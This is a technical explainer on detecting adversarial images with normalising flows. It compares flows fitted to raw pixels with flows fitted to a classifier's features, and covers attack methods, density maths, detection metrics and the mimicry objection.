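# Detecting adversarial examples with normalising flows: modelling a network's features versus modelling raw images

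## Background: adversarial images, normalising flows and detection by likelihood

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a model get it wrong. In images, the change is often too faint to notice. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of a network that correctly labels a picture as a tiger cat, but labels it as a bus after a small, specific change to the pixel values.

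Defenders can try to make the classifier harder to fool, or they can leave it unchanged and add a separate detector that checks each input and rejects suspicious ones. The detector can be a normalising flow (flow for short), an invertible neural network that maps data to a simple distribution and computes an exact probability density for any input. A flow trained only on clean data should give clean inputs a high density and tampered ones a low density, so the designer doesn't need examples of attacks to train it.

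For a given classifier, a flow can model either the image x itself, as a list of pixel values, or the image's features, h = f(x). These features are the activations that the image produces at a chosen layer of the classifier or of an encoder (a pretrained network that turns an image into a vector). Only the flow's input differs between the two cases; the density formula, training procedure and run-time test are the same. The choice comes up in practice, for example in *Adversarial Attack Detection using Normalizing Flows* (Gasimov, 2026), which proposes a density-based safety monitor that runs in parallel with a traffic-sign classifier.

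### Adversarial examples and the attacks that produce them

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give a formal definition. Take an image x that the classifier assigns to its correct class. Another image x′ is adversarial if the classifier assigns it to a different class, if its distance from x is at most ε, and if it is still a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The number ε is the perturbation budget. Two distances matter for the evidence on flows:

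L∞(x, x′) = maxᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

L2(x, x′) = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² )

An L∞ budget limits how much an attacker can change each pixel value, but allows changes to every pixel. An L2 budget limits the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, so the attacker can make larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to many.

L∞ and L2 budgets are easy to misread side by side. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, Croce and Hein use an L∞ budget of 0.031 in one of their experiments, which is about eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so an attacker who changes every value by 0.031 changes the image by an L2 distance of about 1.7. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) allow an L2 distance of 33/255, or 0.13, on the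 same dataset, about a thirteenth as far. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale handwritten digits, they allow 1.5.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute the effect of such small changes to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. Consider a unit that computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. If every input moves by ε in the direction that suits the attacker, the sum shifts by εmn. Since n runs into the thousands, many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the activation even when ε is tiny. With an L∞ budget of 0.25 on MNIST, their one-step attack made a network that normally errs on about 1% of digits misclassify 89.4% of them.

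Five attacks recur in the experiments on density models:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step that moves each pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss L: x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL).
- PGD, projected gradient descent, maximises the same loss in many smaller steps and moves the image back inside the budget after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restart it from many random points within the budget.
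- APGD, or Auto-PGD, is Croce and Hein's version of PGD, which tunes its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, halves them at set checkpoints if progress has stalled, and then resumes from the best point found so far.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack, which Carlini and Wagner (2016) introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looks for the smallest change that works. Its L2 version minimises the squared distance plus c times a penalty, where the penalty is the margin by which the classifier still prefers some other class to the attacker's target. The attacker searches for the smallest weight c that succeeds.
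- The boundary attack of Brendel and colleagues needs no gradients and queries only the classifier's final decision. It starts from a heavily altered image that the classifier already gets wrong, proposes random steps, and keeps those that bring the image closer to the original while the classifier still gets it wrong.

FGSM, PGD and APGD therefore keep the perturbation within a budget fixed in advance but do not minimise it within that limit, whereas the Carlini-Wagner and boundary attacks search for an adversarial image as close to the original as possible. One kind may be much easier to detect than the other, so a detection rate means little unless the attack and its budget are stated. The strength of the attack matters too. Croce and Hein ran a set of attacks built around APGD on more than 50 published models designed to resist attack. In all but one case, they measured lower accuracy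 under attack than the original papers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) review detectors in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* and distinguish attackers who know nothing about the detector from those who know it perfectly. A detector-unaware attack targets only the classifier, while a detector-aware (or adaptive) attack targets the classifier and the detector at once.

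### How a flow assigns a density

We call the flow g, since f already stands for the classifier, and write z = g(x) for the flow's output. The designer fixes the distribution of z in advance, usually as a standard Gaussian, whose density has a simple formula. The density of x then follows from the change-of-variables formula.

Take one dimension first. The function g carries a short interval of width dx around x to an interval of width |dz/dx|·dx around z. Because g is invertible, a data point lies in the first interval exactly when its image lies in the other, so the two intervals hold the same probability:

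p(x)·dx = p(z)·|dz/dx|·dx

Now cancel dx. In D dimensions the interval becomes a small box, and the factor by which g changes the box's volume is the absolute determinant of the Jacobian, the D×D matrix ∂z/∂x that records how each coordinate of z responds to each coordinate of x. Taking logarithms gives the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log|det ∂z/∂x|

The left-hand side is the log-likelihood of x, in nats if the logarithm is natural. The term log p(z) is large when z is near the centre of the Gaussian. The determinant term, also called the volume term, corrects for stretching. Where g spreads a small region of data over a large region of z, each unit of volume around x holds more probability.

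The formula is exact. Kingma and Dhariwal (2018), in *Glow*, count this as an advantage over variational autoencoders, another family of generative models, which yield only a lower bound on the log-likelihood. However, the formula gives the exact density under the fitted model, which can still describe the data poorly.

### Coupling layers, RealNVP and Glow

The obstacle is the determinant. For a CIFAR-10 image the Jacobian has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, and computing the determinant of a general matrix of that size for every image at every training step would be hopelessly slow. The network also has to be invertible, which ordinary networks are not. Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, solve both problems with the affine coupling layer. It splits its input into two parts, x₁ and x₂, and computes

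y₁ = x₁

y₂ = x₂ ⊙ exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. So x₁ passes through untouched, and x₂ undergoes a scaling and a shift whose sizes depend on x₁. The functions s (scale) and t (translation) are ordinary neural networks of any complexity. Nobody ever has to invert them, because anyone who holds the output already has x₁ and can recompute s and t from it:

x₂ = (y₂ − t(y₁)) ⊙ exp(−s(y₁))

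The determinant also takes little computation. Since y₁ does not depend on x₂, the top right block of the Jacobian is zero. The matrix is therefore triangular, and its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries. Those entries are ones for the untouched part and exp(s(x₁)ⱼ) for the rest, so the log-determinant is Σⱼ s(x₁)ⱼ, a sum of numbers the layer has already computed. The dependence of y₂ on x₁ can be arbitrarily complex, because its derivatives lie below the diagonal and do not affect the determinant.

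Each such layer leaves part of its input unchanged, so Dinh and colleagues stack many and alternate which part changes. The stack stays invertible, and its log-determinant is the sum of its layers' log-determinants. Their model, RealNVP, first splits the image like a chessboard, so that one layer adjusts the "black" pixels using the "white" ones and the next does the reverse. After three of these layers, a squeezing step turns each 2×2 block of pixels into four channels at half the resolution, and three more layers split the data by channel. At regular intervals, the model sets half of the numbers aside as finished parts of z, which saves memory and computation.

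Glow keeps the coupling layer but changes the operations around it. Each step rescales and shifts every channel, mixes the channels with a learned invertible matrix (a 1×1 convolution), and then applies a coupling layer. The learned matrix generalises RealNVP's fixed reversal of the channel order between layers. The convolution's log-determinant is also quick to compute, because the same small matrix W, with one row per channel, acts at every position. For an image of height H and width W′, the log-determinant is H·W′·log|det W|.

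Kingma and Dhariwal report 3.35 bits per dimension for Glow on CIFAR-10, against 3.49 for RealNVP (lower is better). Over the 3,072 dimensions of each image, these figures correspond to average log-likelihoods of about −7,130 nats for Glow and −7,430 nats for RealNVP, which are typical magnitudes for image log-likelihoods. Newer designs such as *FARMER* (2025) build image flows from autoregressive transformers but use the same density formula.

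### A coupling layer by hand

A two-dimensional example shows how each part works. The flow is a single coupling layer with s(x₁) = 0.5·x₁ and t(x₁) = −x₁, and the point to score is x = (1.0, 0.8).

The scale is s = 0.5, so the multiplier is exp(0.5) = 1.649, and the shift is t = −1. The layer gives

z₁ = 1.0

z₂ = 0.8 × 1.649 − 1 = 0.319

The Jacobian has the rows (1, 0) and (−0.34, 1.649). Its determinant is 1 × 1.649, whatever the −0.34 might have been, and the logarithm of 1.649 is 0.5, which is s again. Under a standard Gaussian in two dimensions,

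log p(z) = −log(2π) − (1.0² + 0.319²)/2 = −1.838 − 0.551 = −2.389

and therefore

log p(x) = −2.389 + 0.5 = −1.889 nats.

### From a density to a detector

Turning a flow into a detector takes four steps, whether its input is pixels or features.

1. Gather clean data. To model features, run the clean images through the classifier or encoder and store the activations.
2. Train the flow by gradient descent to raise the average log-likelihood of that data. A pixel model also needs a little random noise on each pixel value, because stored pixels are whole numbers and a flow could otherwise pile unlimited density on those exact values.
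3. Compute the log-likelihood of clean data that played no part in training, and choose a threshold from the results. With 1,000 held-out images and a tolerance of 5% false alarms, the threshold goes just above the 50 lowest values.
4. At run time, compute the log-likelihood of each new input and flag the input if the value falls below the threshold.

Suppose the toy flow's threshold, chosen on held-out data, is −5. The point (1.0, 0.8) has a log-likelihood of −1.889, so it passes. The point (1.0, 2.5) has the same determinant term but maps to z₂ = 3.12, far in the tail of the Gaussian. Its log-likelihood is −6.71, so the detector flags it.

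The threshold has to come from data because log-likelihoods are meaningful only in comparison with others from the same fitted flow. Their values depend on the units of the input. For example, dividing all pixel values by 255 raises the log-likelihood of every CIFAR-10 image by about 17,000 nats without changing anything about the images.

Detection by likelihood is a general method that is also used in physics. *Knowledge Distillation of a Normalising Flow for Real-Time Anomaly Detection at LHC* (2026) uses a RealNVP with eight coupling layers on particle-collision records of 57 numbers each and treats low likelihood as the sign of an unusual event. The method assumes that abnormal inputs get low densities, which can be false for images. Because the test flags only low densities, an abnormal input with an unusually high density passes. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing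 Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, show that pixel flows give unusually high densities to some out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs from a different source than the training data.

### AUROC and FPR95

Any single threshold trades false alarms against misses, so papers usually report a measure that covers all thresholds. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector scores a random abnormal input as more abnormal than a random clean one. *In or Out?* (2023) counts ties as half, as is usual. Suppose three clean images have log-likelihoods of −1.9, −2.4 and −4.0 and two adversarial ones have −3.0 and −6.7. The adversarial image has the lower value in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and a value well below that means the detector tends to score adversarial images as more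 normal than clean ones.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a single threshold, the one that gives a 95% true positive rate. Its meaning depends on which class is called "positive", and papers differ on this. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) treat clean data as positive, so FPR95 is the share of abnormal inputs the detector misses when it accepts 95% of clean inputs. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) treats abnormal data as positive, so FPR95 is the share of clean inputs the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of abnormal inputs.

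The same detector can have very different FPR95 values under the two conventions. For example, a detector might score 90% of adversarial images below every clean image and the other 10% with the same distribution as clean images. If the threshold is set to accept 95% of clean images, the detector misses 95% of that second group, so FPR95 is 9.5%. If the threshold is set to catch 95% of adversarial images, the detector must catch half of the second group. This puts the threshold at the median clean score, where half of the clean images are flagged, so FPR95 is 50%. The AUROC is 95% in both cases.

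A detector with a high AUROC can miss many abnormal images in real data as well. In one experiment by Liang and colleagues, the classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 and the abnormal images were cropped from another photograph collection. A baseline detector reached an AUROC of 95.3% but still accepted 34.7% of the abnormal images at the 95% threshold.

### Two things called "latent"

Papers on this subject use "latent" for both the feature vector h = f(x) and the flow output z. Kirichenko and colleagues call the flow output a latent representation, while elsewhere in machine learning the phrase commonly means the inner activations of a classifier or encoder. The notation also varies. *CLIP-Flow* (2025) uses z for the encoder's features and u for the flow output, and *SAFe* (2026) also uses z for a feature vector.

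A pixel flow's output z has little in common with a classifier's features h and is no substitute for them. Training shapes h to separate the classes, and the classifier can discard information that does not help with this. h is often a shorter vector than the image x, and many images can share the same h. A flow discards no information. Its output z has as many numbers as x, and running the flow backwards recovers x in full. When Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the z of pixel flows as a picture, the outlines of the original image were often still visible.

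A detector that models features contains both vectors. The classifier or encoder computes h = f(x), the flow computes z = g(h), and the score is

log p(h) = log p(z) + log|det ∂z/∂h|

The Jacobian term here comes only from the flow. The network f has no volume term because it is generally not invertible, so log p(h) is a density over feature vectors, not images. Two images with the same features get the same score, however much their pixels differ. Raw likelihoods from the two designs are also not comparable, because a density over 512 activations and a density over 3,072 pixel values have different units. Comparing a pixel flow with a feature flow therefore requires AUROC, FPR95 or another measure that depends only on how each detector ranks its inputs.

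## The theoretical case for features and the case against it

The case for modelling features grew out of a failure of pixel flows on OOD images. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 typically gives higher likelihoods to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, than to CIFAR-10 itself. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, argue that likelihood is a sound test and that the properties of image space spoil it. The argument has four premises:

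- The log-likelihood of an image is the sum of a term for its features and a term for its remaining detail.
- The detail term is so much larger that it hides the feature term.
- Abnormal images differ from normal ones in their features.
- A density model can learn the distribution of features well enough to give abnormal features a low density.

The split and the dominance of detail hold up well in experiments. It is less clear that an adversarial image is abnormal in its features, because the attacker alters the detail of an image that shows an ordinary object. A house number among animals and vehicles, by contrast, has ordinary detail but is an unfamiliar object.

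### Splitting the likelihood into features and detail

Because h = f(x) is a fixed function of the image, p(x) is the same as the joint probability p(x, h). The product rule then gives

log p(x) = log p(h) + log p(x | h)

The term log p(h) measures how common the features are, and log p(x | h) measures how common this particular image is among all images with those features. The formula is exact for discrete variables, which include the whole-number pixel values of an image file. Continuous variables need more care, because the images that share a given h generally form a lower-dimensional surface and have no ordinary density in image space. The remedy is to add coordinates r that record what h leaves out, so that x and the pair (h, r) determine each other. The sum then gains a volume term:

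log p(x) = log p(h) + log p(r | h) + log|det ∂(h, r)/∂x|

Suppose, as an extreme case, that h is just the class label, with ten equally common classes. Then log p(h) = −log 10, or −2.3 nats, while Glow's average log-likelihood on CIFAR-10 is about −7,130 nats. Fetaya and colleagues use this difference to explain why a model with excellent likelihoods can be a poor classifier, because ignoring the labels completely lowers its average log-likelihood by at most 2.3 nats per image.

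Features carry more than a label, so we need to measure how much of a flow's likelihood comes from the object and how much from fine detail. Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) did this with a three-scale Glow in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*. The model sets part of its output aside after each of the first two scales, so the log-likelihood is a sum of three contributions, one per scale. The earlier scales, which mainly capture fine detail, dominated the total. The last scale captured the object, since swapping the last-scale outputs of two images and running the flow backwards also swapped the objects' classes.

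The detail terms were also nearly the same for every training set. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained separate Glow models on CIFAR-10, on the similar but finer-grained CIFAR-100, on SVHN and on a broad collection of 80 million small images. The rank correlation between the likelihoods was above 0.96 for every pair of models, but the mean correlation between the last-scale contributions alone was only 0.26.

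Another test combined the amplitudes of one image's Fourier transform with the phases of another's. The mixed image looks like the one that supplied the phases, but its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with the likelihood of the image that supplied the amplitudes and below 0.05 with the likelihood of the image it resembles.

Scoring images by the last-scale contribution alone raised the AUROC for SVHN against CIFAR-10 from 8.8% to 92.9%. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, it rose only from 51.7% to 60.0%. This detector uses no classifier, so the result is stronger evidence for the split than for any particular choice of features.

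In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) explain the imbalance using variational autoencoders that describe an image in several layers of variables, from fine detail up to overall content. Each layer's log-probability is a sum over its variables, so the detail layers, which have the most variables, outweigh the layers that describe overall content. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) tests the same hypothesis with a model restricted to local features.

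The type of network also matters. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutions, which work on neighbouring pixels, with fully connected layers and trained the model on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The model fit the data much worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9, but its AUROC for detecting MNIST digits rose from 15% to 81%.

### How small the class signal is

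A standard Gaussian in d dimensions shows how much log-likelihood varies among ordinary inputs. Its log-density at z is −(d/2)·log 2π − ‖z‖²/2. For random draws, ‖z‖² has variance 2d, so the log-density has standard deviation √(d/2), or about 39 nats at d = 3,072. In a pixel flow, the volume term adds further variation because images vary in how much texture they have.

The signal that separates two classes can be much smaller. A generative classifier computes p(x | y) for each class y and picks the largest. Fetaya and colleagues show that, with C equally common classes, the correct class gets a probability of at least 1 − δ if its log-likelihood exceeds every other by

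log C + log((1 − δ)/δ)

For ten classes and 99.999% certainty, this is 2.3 + 11.5 = 13.8 nats. (Fetaya and colleagues give "about 6", which is the value in base-10 logarithms.) A model can therefore be almost certain of the class even when the right label and the best wrong one differ in log-likelihood by only a third of a standard deviation.

If abnormal images score exactly 13.8 nats lower than normal ones, and scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 39 nats, the detector's AUROC is only 60%. In a 512-dimensional feature space that preserved the whole gap, the standard deviation would be 16 nats and the AUROC would be 73%.

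Shortening the vector therefore helps, but it isn't enough to make a good detector. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that their encoder turns 3,072 pixel values into 1,792 features, which is too small a reduction for high dimension alone to explain why pixel flows fail. Features also have to widen the gap between normal and abnormal inputs, and training a classifier does widen the gaps between its classes.

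### What adversarial noise costs in pixel space

The same arithmetic favours modelling pixels when the abnormality is in the detail. Suppose natural images vary with a standard deviation of 0.05 along each of 1,000 directions in pixel space, and an attack shifts the image by 8/255, or 0.031, along each of them. In a Gaussian model, a shift of size a along a direction with standard deviation s lowers the log-density by a²/(2s²) on average. That is 0.197 nats per direction and 197 nats in total, or five standard deviations of 39 nats. At ε = 0.1, the log-density falls by 2,000 nats. A pixel density model should easily flag such dense noise, even though a person can barely see it.

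Under the small L2 limit of 0.13 that Fetaya and colleagues set on CIFAR-10, the entire perturbation lowers the log-likelihood by about 3.3 nats, however the attacker divides it among those 1,000 directions. This drop is far too small to stand out. The natural spread s matters as much as the limit, because the drop is inversely proportional to the square of s. The same perturbation in directions with a spread of 0.005, such as brightness differences between neighbouring pixels in a clear sky, would lower the log-likelihood by 335 nats. An attacker who knows the density model would avoid those directions.

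Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, provide evidence that real pixel flows respond to dense noise in this way. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and added Gaussian noise to SVHN images. Without noise, the flow gave the SVHN images higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 images, as usual. A little noise was enough to reverse this order. Once its standard deviation exceeded about 0.01, the AUROC for detecting SVHN images by their lower likelihoods was close to 100%.

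Kim and Yoon explain the reversal with a formula from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021). Let P be the distribution of clean images, Q the distribution of other images, and p the fitted density. The average log-likelihood of clean images minus that of the others equals

KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly p fits a distribution and is zero only for a perfect fit. H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. House numbers are simpler than CIFAR-10 photographs, so H(Q) is smaller than H(P), and the difference can be negative even if the flow fits P perfectly. Independent noise raises H(Q), which increases the difference.

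Kim and Yoon's proofs assume independent noise, so they don't cover adversarial perturbations, which the attacker computes from the image. The Gaussian calculation above similarly assumes that the shift has no systematic relation to where the image already lies in the distribution. An attack could raise each image's density by moving the image towards the average along every direction.

### Features add no information about the image

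Since f computes h from x, any detector that works on features is also a detector that works on images: it runs f and then applies its test. It follows that the best possible detector on images is at least as good as the best possible detector on features. The data-processing inequality expresses this in terms of divergences. If P is the distribution of clean images, Q that of attacked ones, and P_h and Q_h the distributions of their features, then

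KL(Q_h‖P_h) ≤ KL(Q‖P)

Someone who knew both distributions exactly could not tell clean images from adversarial ones any better by using features instead of raw images. Features can therefore help only by making the distributions easier to estimate, which matters because the designer has a limited number of images and usually no examples of future attacks.

There are good reasons to expect a flow to work better on features than on raw images. Ding and colleagues point out that pixel distance is a poor measure of how much two pictures differ in content, since shifting a picture sideways can move it a long way in pixel space while the object stays the same. A classifier or encoder has learned to give such pictures similar features, so the features form clusters that a density model can fit with less data. The encoder f may also have learned from labels, or from millions of images, that the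 flow never had. The features h contain no information that was not already in the image x, but f uses what it learned from that extra data to compute them.

Kirichenko and colleagues show that for any bounded density, finite training set and finite list of other images, there is a second density that has the same values on the training set and values as high as one likes on the listed images. The construction keeps the original density in tiny balls around the training images and moves the remaining probability into tiny balls around the others. Both densities have the same training likelihood, so maximum likelihood alone gives no reason to prefer either. In practice, which density is learned depends on the flow's architecture. Coupling layers on pixels tend to learn to predict a pixel from its neighbours, which works on almost any picture. When a flow models features instead, the encoder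 has already removed much of that local regularity.

What the encoder removes can also be the evidence, and no density over h can recover it.

### The mimicry objection

A classifier computes its decision from its last-layer features, so a successful attack has to move those features into the region of a wrong class. If they end up where the features of that class's clean images usually lie, a feature flow gives them a typical density and does not detect the attack. Gasimov calls this objection the "Semantic Alignment Paradox".

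The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes an attack by Sabour and colleagues that directly mimics the features of another image. The attacker chooses a target image from another class and a layer of the network, then searches for an image within an L∞ distance of ε from the original whose activations at that layer are as close as possible to those of the target. When Sabour and colleagues converted the resulting activations back into pictures, the pictures resembled the target image.

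Attacks that aim only at the label can have a similar effect. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) measures Euclidean distances between activations in the last convolutional layer. Many adversarial images had activations far from those of real images in their original class, and the great majority had activations close to those of the class the attacker wanted.

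A one-dimensional example shows when mimicry defeats a detector. Two equally common classes have Gaussian features with variance 1, centred at −4 and +4, and the classifier's boundary is at 0. An attacker starts with an image whose feature value is −4.

- An attack that stops at the boundary leaves the feature in the gap between the classes. Each Gaussian is 8 nats below its peak there, and the two contributions add up, which gives back log 2 = 0.7 nats. The log-density is therefore about 7.3 nats below that of a class centre.
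- An attack that carries the feature to +4 loses nothing, because the density there is exactly what it was at −4.
- An attack that goes on to +7 overshoots the wrong class and loses 4.5 nats.

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector accepts features within about 1.96 of either centre. To fool both the classifier and the detector, the attacker has to move the feature from −4 to at least +2.04. This distance of 6.04 is about 50% more than the 4 needed to fool the classifier alone, but an attacker allowed a large enough perturbation can still succeed.

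This suggests that detection depends heavily on the attack's stopping rule. Carlini-Wagner and boundary attacks stay as close to the original image as they can, so they should tend to stop in the gap between classes, where a feature flow can flag them but the small pixel changes give a pixel flow little to detect. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has flipped, so the image's features may land in the middle of the wrong class or overshoot it, but the dense noise greatly lowers the image's likelihood under a pixel flow.

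The features of an adversarial image need not mimic those of a clean one, though. If a last layer takes 512 features and gives ten outputs, the outputs depend on at most ten directions in feature space. When an attack targets only the classifier, its loss does not depend on the other 502 directions, so the attack may disturb them in ways that no clean image does. A flow over all 512 features could then flag the image. The objection to using features is stronger when the attacker also targets the features, as Sabour and colleagues did, or the detector itself.

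### Conditioning on the predicted class

A detector can also take the predicted class into account. In one version of Ding and colleagues' method, the classifier predicts a class c from the features, and the density model then computes log p(h | c) instead of log p(h). This tests whether the features are normal for that class, which is stricter than testing whether they are normal for any class.

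Conditioning on the predicted class changes very little in the one-dimensional example. At the boundary, the loss is 8 nats instead of 7.3, because the other class no longer contributes. An image pushed to +4 gets the label of the class at +4, and its loss is still zero. When h comes from the last layer, the prediction is a function of h, so conditioning on the prediction adds no evidence.

The classifier's prediction adds new evidence when the features come from an earlier layer or a separate encoder. Suppose an attack flips the classifier's label but leaves a second encoder's feature at −4. The unconditional density at −4 is typical, but the log-density conditional on the predicted class, centred at +4, is 8²/2 = 32 nats below its peak, so the image stands out. To evade detection, the attacker must also move the second encoder's feature.

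The same test can be applied to pixels, but in the class-conditional models that Fetaya and colleagues trained, the likelihoods under the right label and under the best wrong one were too similar for the wrong label to stand out. They note that if such a model classifies well, the likelihood for a given class has to fall towards the decision boundary, which could make an image with the wrong label look abnormal. But the 13.8-nat gap calculated earlier is small compared with the variation between ordinary images.

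### Density rankings depend on the coordinates

All of this assumes that a low density marks an abnormal input. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, question that assumption even for a model that matches the true density exactly. An invertible change of coordinates keeps all the information about an object, so it should not change whether the object counts as abnormal. But the volume term in the change-of-variables formula changes the density, and can reverse which of two points has the higher density.

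A single activation function can reverse which of two points has the higher density. If x follows a standard Gaussian, its density is 0.399 at x = 0 and 0.054 at x = 2, so x = 2 looks more unusual. The function z = tanh(x), which many neural networks have used, is invertible but squeezes the tails. Its slope is 1 at x = 0 and 0.071 at x = 2. Dividing each density of x by the slope at that point gives the density of z, which is 0.399 for the point at x = 0 and 0.764 for the point at x = 2.

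Le Lan and Dinh prove that an invertible map can put points in any order of density. If the original density is strictly positive on a convex space, we can choose any score for each point, as long as the scores vary continuously and stay above some positive number. Some invertible map then gives each point a density equal to its score. The map only needs to stretch or compress one coordinate, by the ratio of the old density to the score.

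Fixing the shape of the distribution does not help either. In two or more dimensions, a map can swap the densities of any two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was. For example, a normal point and an outlier can exchange densities while the distribution remains a standard Gaussian.

The result applies to features as much as to pixels. Le Lan and Dinh say that the problem can persist even when a representation has few dimensions and contains only information relevant to the task. Their maps are deliberately constructed worst cases, but the choice of representation also matters a lot in practice. Using the same kind of density model and the same OOD datasets, Ding and colleagues measured average AUROCs from 64% to 93% depending on which of three self-supervised encoders supplied the features.

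A detector can avoid dependence on the choice of coordinates by dividing the density of clean data by a background density, because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels. Schirrmeister and colleagues used a Glow model trained on 80 Million Tiny Images as the background, and the AUROC for distinguishing SVHN from CIFAR-10 rose from 8.8% to 93.9%. However, the designer has to choose the background, which amounts to guessing what abnormal inputs look like.

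*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that a detector using only the density of normal inputs also relies on a guess about abnormal ones, namely that they are spread uniformly over the space. The best possible score is the ratio of the abnormal density to the normal density. If the abnormal density is constant, ranking inputs by low normal density gives the same order as this ratio, and therefore the best possible AUROC. Järve and colleagues suspect that some transformation of the space always makes abnormal inputs uniform, but they leave this open.

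Adversarial inputs are far from uniformly distributed in either pixel space or feature space. In pixel space, they all lie within ε of a clean image. In feature space, they cluster among the wrong class's clean images, to the extent that they mimic that class's features. Modelling pixels and modelling features therefore both rely on imperfect assumptions about where attacks end up, and which assumption is better depends on the attack.

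### A near-perfect model with undetectable attacks

Fetaya and colleagues prove that a close fit to the data does not guarantee that a density model will detect attacks on its own predictions. Their example is a class-conditional model, used as both classifier and detector, on data from two equally common classes in d dimensions.

Most points of class 0 lie in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius 1 + Δ, and a small share λ₁ is spread evenly inside the unit ball. Most points of class 1 lie in a shell between radius 2 and radius 3, and an even smaller share λ₂ lies inside the same unit ball. The model describes class 1 perfectly. Its one simplification is to treat class 0 as uniform over the whole ball of radius 1 + Δ.

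In high dimensions this simplification barely worsens the fit, because nearly all the volume of a ball is close to its surface. Suppose d = 200, Δ = 0.1, λ₁ = 0.0002 and λ₂ = 0.000002. The unit ball fills only one part in 190 million of the larger ball, so the model places almost no class-0 points there, although 0.02% of the class-0 points in the data are there. The KL divergence between the data and the model is below 0.004 nats in both directions, which would be an extremely good fit for an image model.

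Inside the unit ball, though, a point belongs to class 0 with a probability of 99%, while the model assigns it to class 1 with a probability of 99.7%. An attacker can take any class-0 point in the thin shell, where the model classifies it correctly, and move it inwards by at most 0.1. This flips the prediction without changing the true class. It also raises the log-density under the model by about 5.9 nats, so a threshold on low density cannot catch the attack. Nearly half of all data points lie in that shell and are vulnerable to this attack, and the formal theorem guarantees a share above one third.

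A detector using the true density would also miss the attack, because that density rises even more, by about 10.6 nats. The attacked point is a normal member of class 0 that the model mislabels. A separate flow monitoring a classifier would have the same problem whenever the classifier mislabels entirely normal inputs.

Fetaya and colleagues describe the weakness as a property of the data more than of the learning method, but they don't claim that photographs have this geometry. The construction also works for any vectors with enough dimensions, and a vector of 512 features has more than the 200 used here. With features, Δ would be a distance between feature vectors, and limiting each pixel's change to 8/255 does not directly limit how far the features can move.

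## How a flow is fitted to a network's features

The designer first chooses a network and a layer, because where an attacked image ends up in feature space depends on the features used. The designer then turns the layer's output into a vector, normalises it, deals with directions in which the features hardly vary, fits a flow to the vectors from clean images, and chooses a score and a threshold. The network that computes the features stays frozen, so the detector does not change the classifier's predictions.

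### The network and the layer

A common choice is to fit the flow to the output of the classifier's penultimate layer, just before the class scores. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander use this layer in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) because it holds all the information the classifier needs for its decision. Its output is a vector of 512 numbers in the convolutional network ResNet18 and 2,048 in the larger ResNet50.

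Classifiers of similar accuracy can differ greatly in how well their features suit a density model. Cook and colleagues fitted a flow to the features of each of 80 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested how well the flow detected pictures of textures. The AUROC was higher for networks whose features form tight clusters by class (a correlation of 0.72), but tightness had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.02). Tight clusters should help detect adversarial examples whose features fall between clusters, but not those whose features reach the middle of one.

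The features can also come from a separate encoder. *SAFe*, a system that finds unfamiliar objects in road scenes, uses encoders trained on images without labels. Replacing a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet with a version of the same network trained without labels raised average precision from 51.9% to 68.7%. Average precision measures how well the scores rank anomalous pixels above normal ones. For adversarial images, though, a detector with a separate encoder may also need the classifier's predicted class.

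### From a feature map to a vector

Most layers of a convolutional network output a map with a list of activations at each position. An 8×8 map with 512 channels contains 32,768 numbers, more than ten times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, so fitting a flow to the whole map would lose the advantage of modelling a short vector.

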